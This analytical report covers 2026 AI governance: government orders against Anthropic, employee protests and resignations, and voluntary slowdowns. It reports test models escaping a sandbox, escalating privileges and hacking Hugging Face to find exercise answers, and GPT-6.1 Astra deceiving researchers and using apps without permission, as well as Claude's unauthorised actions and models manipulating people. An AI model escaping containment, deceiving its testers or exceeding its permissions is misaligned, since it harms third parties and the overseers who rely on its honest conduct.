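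Anthropic's competitors didn't hold out with it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's post. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, but it also allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon has since signed deals with eight of Anthropic's rivals, according to OraCore, a technology site. By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

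OraCore estimates that Anthropic's immediate risk was losing $150 million a year in defence revenue and another $100 million in expected contracts. The defence revenue is only about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, but the company also feared losing as much as $5 billion in sales. An AI company that wants to keep limits on how customers use its models has to consider whether the government might scare off its other customers too.

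Rivals gained more from this dispute than from the summer's delays, and they gained because they were willing to relax a restriction that Anthropic had. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem, but here the government added to the pressure.

Some people suspected that the June order continued the dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans at first to restrict similar models from other companies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes revenge a less convincing explanation. But officials held a month of talks with OpenAI before its launch, whereas they sent Anthropic a letter and gave it about 90 minutes to comply.

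### Should officials have this much discretion?

Speed is the best argument for discretionary orders. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, whereas Commerce withdrew Fable 5 on the day it sent its letter. If a model were helping people attack hospitals or power stations, few people would want to wait for Congress. Aviation authorities can similarly ground an aircraft before they know exactly what is wrong with it.

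An order also removes one of a company's usual reasons for not acting, the fear of angering shareholders. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it switched off its flagship product. Shareholders might have found it hard to forgive the company for doing that voluntarily, but they couldn't reasonably blame its directors for obeying the law. The order didn't remove the pressure to compete, though, because it bound only one company.

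The main objection to the directive is that nobody outside the government could tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Every AI company's safeguards have some weakness, and Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company. A company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it and may try to please officials instead.

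Arbitrary orders could also make AI less safe. Amazon's researchers did useful work by finding the jailbreak. If the government can order a product off the market the same week such a flaw is reported, companies may let fewer outsiders test their models or discourage testers from sharing what they find. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work for goods that inspectors can track by serial number, but not for software.

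Officials who restrict AI companies at their own discretion can also easily lift the restrictions. Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, which it dropped before the end of the month. Officials can reverse a decision this quickly for good reasons, such as new test results, or because a company has made a deal with them. Outsiders can't easily tell which unless officials publish their reasons.

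Both companies asked for a more predictable process. When Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A law could offer that protection without slowing the government much. For example, it could let an agency stop any company's model immediately, but have the order expire after 14 days unless the agency had published its evidence and persuaded a judge to uphold the order. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend the suspension of Fable 5 in court by 26 June or let the model return then. The model actually returned four days later, by agreement.

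## Employee protests and resignations, from Project Maven to 2026

Employees can't order an AI company to stop, but they often know about a dangerous model long before officials do, and the company needs them to build the next one. In 2018, protests by thousands of Google employees got the company out of Project Maven, a military AI project that then continued without it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow their industry. Six weeks later, one researcher's resignation led politicians in two countries to talk about human extinction. It is much harder to show that these actions changed the pace of AI development.

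### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Employees of an AI company can use their voice in several ways:

- They can try to persuade their managers, who are free to ignore them. In 2015 an engineer at the aircraft maker Boeing asked whether new flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and that weakness contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.
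- They can refuse particular work, which holds it up if few other people can do it. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it.
- They can inform regulators or the public. This may cost them their jobs, and it changes little unless somebody outside has the power to act.

Employees' protests carry more weight when they threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they demanded Sam Altman's return. But resignations can weaken protest inside a company, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways. Once shippers could use lorries, the customers who would have complained loudest switched, and the railways, which could rely on public money, had little reason to improve.

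Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can completely leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who resigns from an AI company because it might cause a catastrophe is in just as much danger after leaving.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out in early 2018, about 4,000 of them, less than 5% of the workforce, signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

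Google announced in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019. It also published a set of AI principles that ruled out surveillance that broke international norms, as well as weapons. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

Giving up Maven cost Google very little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Google's executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been about 0.2% of Google's 2018 revenue. Employees who asked an AI company to stop training better models would be asking for much more, because those models are nearly its whole business.

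Other companies continued the work. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, took over a large part of it. In May 2024 the company won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage, satellite images and other data to help officers find targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest may have delayed Maven while the Pentagon replaced Google, but there is no good evidence of a long delay.

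Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after less than seven years. Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership as one reason for the new principles, and argued that democracies should lead. That December, the Pentagon began offering Google's Gemini to its staff.

By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Maven letter had worked when Google badly wanted to keep its engineers happy and had little to lose by doing what they asked.

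### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also stopped them from revealing that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken any, and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares and later founded the AI Futures Project.

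In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
- allow open criticism that protects trade secrets;
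- promise not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal.

The protest over exit agreements got quick results. It targeted a practice that OpenAI couldn't easily defend and could give up with little loss. The protest made it easier for employees to speak, which might eventually affect the pace of development, but it didn't give anyone outside the company the power to act on what they said.

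### What the law protects

California's SB 53 partly met the demand for legal protection. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable grounds to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

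The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. An employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees.

The protection has large gaps, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and most of the people who train models. It also covers only reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, not disclosures to journalists, the public or independent safety organisations. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

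The case of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew attention in September, illustrates these limits. He trained models rather than assessing their risks, and he used social media to warn about the whole industry's direction. If he had stayed and Anthropic had fired him for the same posts, SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped him.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors in every job, and would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to take these rights away. Employees could report a company's failure to deal with a serious danger even if it had broken no law. The bill also provides for reinstatement and double back pay. But it protects reports to managers, regulators and Congress, so an employee who went straight to a newspaper would still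 be taking a risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

Employees' warnings became much easier to believe in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's account of what the models then did:

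1. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that stood between the test machines and the outside world.
2. They gave themselves more privileges until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They worked out that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might have the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to look for them.

OpenAI thinks the models were extremely focused on finding a solution. Nobody had told them to attack another company, which is not very reassuring, since it means an ordinary goal and a badly secured test were enough to lead to an attack. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says hundreds of agents took part.

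Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents about a week apart, and Benton writes that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. PBS reported that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model, according to notes in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

These attacks reached other companies' computers, which made them hard to keep secret. An accident that stayed within a developer's own network might never become public. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If so, employees are often the only other source of this information.

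### What the employees asked for in July

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise them.

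A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, as Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of each company's share on the first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
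| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| **Google and Google DeepMind** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is probably too high, because some signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Another 62 people at Meta signed. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX's AI division was missing.

Senior people were far more likely to sign than the average employee. Senior signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and the heads of safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed and wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month. Support extended beyond safety researchers to some recruiters and salespeople.

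The signatories had different views on slowing AI down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

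OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped word it. In the Maven letter, Google's employees had asked their own chief executive to give something up, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government to act and had their employers' agreement. Signing was therefore less risky than most protests, although almost a quarter of the first signatories still hid their names.

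The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the most obvious objection, from former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." This applies to Amodei and the people in charge of research, but hardly to a junior engineer. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed for another reason, complaining on the day Meta's chief scientist signed that rival companies' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

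Others thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares said it still played down the danger. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to destroy humanity. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's concern but thinks stronger language would have put off many of the signatories.

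### The people who left

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. He believes that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks that just holding progress at its current speed could be a success, and that the technical means to do so can be built, but that political will and protection from competition law are missing. He expects political will to be hard to find while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies, which is why he moved to an outside evaluator.

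Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get to superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful.

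He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from making the company look valuable. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise their price. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he predicted that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. His account is useful evidence of the mood inside Anthropic, but much weaker evidence of what the company had done.

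Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Benton, who had already left, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

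Their support mattered because people can dismiss someone who has just quit as disgruntled or badly informed. It is harder to dismiss the head of alignment science that way, because he had a good reason to keep his employer happy. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. He mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's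 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying this "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

Robinson's argument is more directly about pace than Coxon's, because the company can learn from failures only if it survives them and has time to fix the cause before the next launch. He had also seen how the company prepared its launches, so he could judge better than most whether it was rushing.

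Two days before his essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They allegedly gave it to an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI didn't say what the information was or who received it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

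Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Companies need to protect secrets, since a stolen technique could help a rival or a hostile government. But if safety researchers can't share evidence with independent experts, the company controls what those experts see. SB 53 would protect the three employees if OpenAI had fired them for a qualifying report to their managers, but not for the alleged disclosure to an outside organisation.

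The fired researchers warned in an open letter that their dismissal could have a chilling effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, because employees who don't know exactly where the limit is may say nothing.

### Did the protests cause what followed?

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar message when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Within roughly 48 hours of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slower pace within the week.

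Things that happen after a resignation don't necessarily happen because of it, and several of the important steps came earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 4 August | A US congressman endorses the statement |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than any it has released |
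| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws call the summer's incidents a warning |
| By 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist publicly rejects racing at all costs |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 13 September | Amodei agrees with much of what Coxon said and publishes his plan for pacing |

The incidents were an important common cause. Gottheimer (2026), the congressman who endorsed the employees' statement, cited the escaped models before he mentioned the statement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), written five days before Coxon resigned, also pointed to models that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Amodei gave two reasons for a slower pace, the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, and neither depended on anyone resigning.

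Public opinion had changed too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that most people came to oppose data centers only around February and March 2026, partly because they feared higher electricity bills. By September, 64% of respondents in one poll thought building data centers rapidly was a bad idea. Coxon's audience already disliked the industry before hearing the warning that it might kill them.

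Luck probably also played some part. Lichtenberg describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's enormous audience is therefore no reason to think he was better informed than Leike or Geoffrey Hinton, who had much more experience and had given similar warnings.

The resignation still mattered. The incidents had been public for over a month without causing a reaction nearly as strong as that week's, and Amodei responded to Coxon by name. Most likely, the incidents and the public's mood made a strong reaction possible, and the resignation, especially the support from Hubinger and Marks, helped determine when it came. Without Coxon, another accident or departure might have set off a similar reaction a few months later.

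The July statement seems to have had less effect on the companies. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of the growing concern, but they were also investigating the incidents, which would have been a good reason by itself. OpenAI started training its more powerful model exactly a month after its chief scientist and chief research officer signed the statement. This was consistent with the statement, which asked only for the ability to slow down later.

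Governments did more in the following weeks. The UN Security Council met to discuss the incidents, and Altman and Amodei both spoke. Headlines in *AI Safety Newsletter* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) record a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China by 29 September and an accord between six AI companies and the White House by 13 October. The employees had asked for an international effort, but governments had many other reasons to start talking by then.

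### Should worried employees leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that these companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He doubts that government regulation will arrive in time.

He accepts that there are good reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. Safety researchers at a frontier company can study models that nobody outside has seen, and they may persuade colleagues to delay a launch. Pachocki rejects recklessness but makes a related case for continuing to build. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI.

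Resignations can also make the remaining staff less cautious on average. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are worried about safety. If 10 of the 30 leave and aren't replaced, the worried share falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90). If the company hires 10 replacements, the share is 23% if three of them are worried and 20% if none are. It returns to 30% only if all 10 are worried.

Hirschman saw this problem on the Nigerian railways. It matters most if influence depends on numbers, as in a petition or threatened walkout. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because about nine in ten of them had signed. Twenty worried people out of 90 would be far below that share, but 30 out of 100 already were.

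The calculation also assumes that the 10 who leave have no further influence. One of them might reach more people in a day than all 30 had reached in years, and a few of the 70 colleagues who weren't worried might change their minds. But public departures probably work best when some allies stay. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned before Coxon did, there might have been nobody senior at Anthropic to confirm what he said.

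It is hard to measure how much influence people have by staying, and they have an incentive to overestimate it. Bengio admits that he used to believe what he needed to believe to continue his research. Hirschman noticed something similar among US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts hoping to prevent something worse, while colleagues learned to treat their objections as routine. Coxon described a resigned atmosphere at the companies, where people thought the race would happen anyway, so they concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

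An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a launch that went ahead despite a failed safety test. Someone who can't name a recent decision they changed has less reason to think staying is worthwhile. This criterion undervalues junior researchers, whose influence may come later, and ignores work such as a new monitoring technique that every company can use.

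### Replacements, shares and new competitors

Benton describes a dilemma that many of his former colleagues feel. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. How much a departure slows a company depends on how quickly it can find replacements.

If 10 of a company's 100 researchers leave and it takes six months to replace them, the company loses 5% of a year's work, or about two and a half weeks. If their replacements are 90% as productive as the people who left, it then loses another 1% a year, or less than four days. Resignations on this scale would barely affect the pace of development, even if none of the 10 joined a rival.

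The effect could be much larger if the 10 included people with rare skills. Few researchers have led a frontier training run, and Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a sign that they are hard to replace. If most of a pretraining team jointly refused to work on a model, they could delay it for months, but no such refusal is publicly known.

Safety researchers have less power of this kind. If the whole safety team left, the company could keep training at full speed unless its own rules or the law required the team's approval. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned, and the company's development didn't noticeably slow. So the people most likely to resign over safety are often not the ones whose absence would delay the next model, though Coxon was an exception.

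AI is also making employees easier to replace. If models already write most of a company's code and do more of the research each month, as Joseph described, a walkout in two years might matter much less than one today, so workers who want to use this power have a reason to act soon.

Shares make leaving expensive. Employees usually earn them over several years, so someone due to receive $1 million of shares a year gives up that much for every year they leave early, and the loss can grow quickly if the company's value is rising. But people who have already received and sold their shares can afford to resign, and Anthropic's listing should make selling easier. Shares may therefore discourage newer employees from resigning while making it easier for those who have worked there longer.

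Employees who leave may also start another AI company. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence a month after he left in 2024, and Murati started Thinking Machines in 2025. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a competitor usually increases the danger. Anthropic's founders would answer that a more careful competitor improves the others, but their departure still added a company to the race.

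A job outside the race avoids this problem. Benton chose an evaluator, and Bengio wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's commitments for computing and other spending average about the same amount per day over the next year. Researchers who need to experiment on the most capable models would have to give up much of that work if they moved, unless the frontier companies gave outsiders access.

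## The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without any government ordering them to. OpenAI delayed one major model because it might be too good at hacking, and cancelled another that had tried to deceive its testers. Anthropic put off its next large training run. Earlier in the year, though, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, because it didn't want to stop alone.

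### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

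Competitors copied the idea. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits the companies had set themselves. This is better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's hiring story, because rivals adopted the practice rather than just showing interest in it.

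But the promises had exceptions, which became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A year later it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if any competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. When two companies both have this exception, either can release the other from its promises by falling short on safeguards.

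In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on at full speed. Anthropic also argued that tests rarely show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

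RogerDearnaley, commenting on a post by StanislavKrym, used rough numbers to illustrate the case against Anthropic stopping alone. In this example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds the most powerful systems first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good result, compared with 60% if it stops.

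This assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic made every company hurry enough to lower both figures by ten points, carrying on would also give 60%, and Anthropic would have achieved nothing by taking part.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a weaker one, to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Only a leader has time to spare in the race model, too. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and when leads are this short, it could often say in good faith that it isn't.

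Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed limit, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A critic quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* blamed the companies for not pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law, which might have kept the race from escalating. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic could therefore drop the promise without asking anyone outside the company.

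Customers can reward a company for taking a stand. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. But that dispute was in the news every day, whereas few customers would notice a change to the rules for training future models.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it cancelled

OpenAI first slowed down by pausing some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

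This reversed the two companies' usual roles. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so this delay lasted weeks at most. The company had also started training a much more powerful model in late August. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement for the training pauses at both companies. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the statement but wanted companies to act proactively next time. The pauses had come only after AI agents attacked other companies.

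OpenAI acted earlier, cancelling the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company gave up the launch because in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, for example by using apps without permission.

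The improvement OpenAI wanted to sell, a model that could work alone for hours, also made these faults more dangerous. A person who approves every action has a chance to notice when the model oversteps, but an unsupervised model can do a lot of damage and then lie about it.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public evidence that safety testing inside a frontier AI company can stop a release. OpenAI's own researchers found the problem, and the company gave up a launch that was weeks away, even though it was trying to raise money. Four days after the news broke, David Robinson accused OpenAI of releasing models first and fixing them later. The cancellation is a counterexample, though one success doesn't show that the company's checks are reliable.

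The safety researchers' power is harder to judge. They supplied the evidence, but they may not have been able to stop the launch if the company's managers had wanted to go ahead. The model's faults were also bad for business, since customers who give an AI access to their email and files don't want one that lies to them. Managers would probably be less willing to cancel a model that worked well for customers but worried researchers for more speculative reasons.

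OpenAI cancelled the release but kept working on the same base model. Pretraining produces a base model, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Changing that later training is much quicker than pretraining a new model.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in use by 23 November, less than eight weeks after the cancellation became public. On that day, three computer scientists posted a paper crediting it with their main ideas. Customers therefore waited at most about eight weeks longer than planned for an improved model, and OpenAI kept developing the underlying technology throughout.

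### Anthropic's first pause and Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave similar tasks to pretraining researchers. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security conditions before it could return to its usual work.

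Conditions like these make more sense than a fixed end date, because the work continues until the team has fixed the problem. Their weakness is that Anthropic wrote them and decided when its teams had met them. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development altogether.

On 12 September Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella quickly agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, described the call to slow down as the industry's first brake on itself, following earlier brakes by OpenAI's board in 2023 and the US government in June.

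Amodei thinks earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Trying to learn from them how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. If he is right, a delay is worth more now, but only when companies use the time for that research.

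He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps by itself. Amodei also made clear that he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

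### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, described several further measures:

- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, so that it could protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved.
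- It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was now moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use that model in research on making future models more capable.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped because of the pause in releases. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). This delay may have slowed the company's research more than the pause in releases did, because its researchers had to work without the model.

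Moving staff could matter even more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The next 100 include several senior leaders. A hundred people are less than 2% of the Anthropic staff listed on LinkedIn in July, but a much larger share of the people who know how to build a frontier model. If they stay in their new jobs, capabilities research will still be without their work long after January.

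Amodei says Anthropic used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total is hard to interpret because a single serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones. Still, Anthropic seems to have had a lot to fix before training a model that thieves would badly want to steal.

Anthropic introduced the 14-day wait in response to recursive self-improvement. Weeks before announcing it, the company had disclosed that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for concern. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety researchers may still use a new model from the first day, and that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic thus avoided making another open-ended promise like the one it dropped in February.

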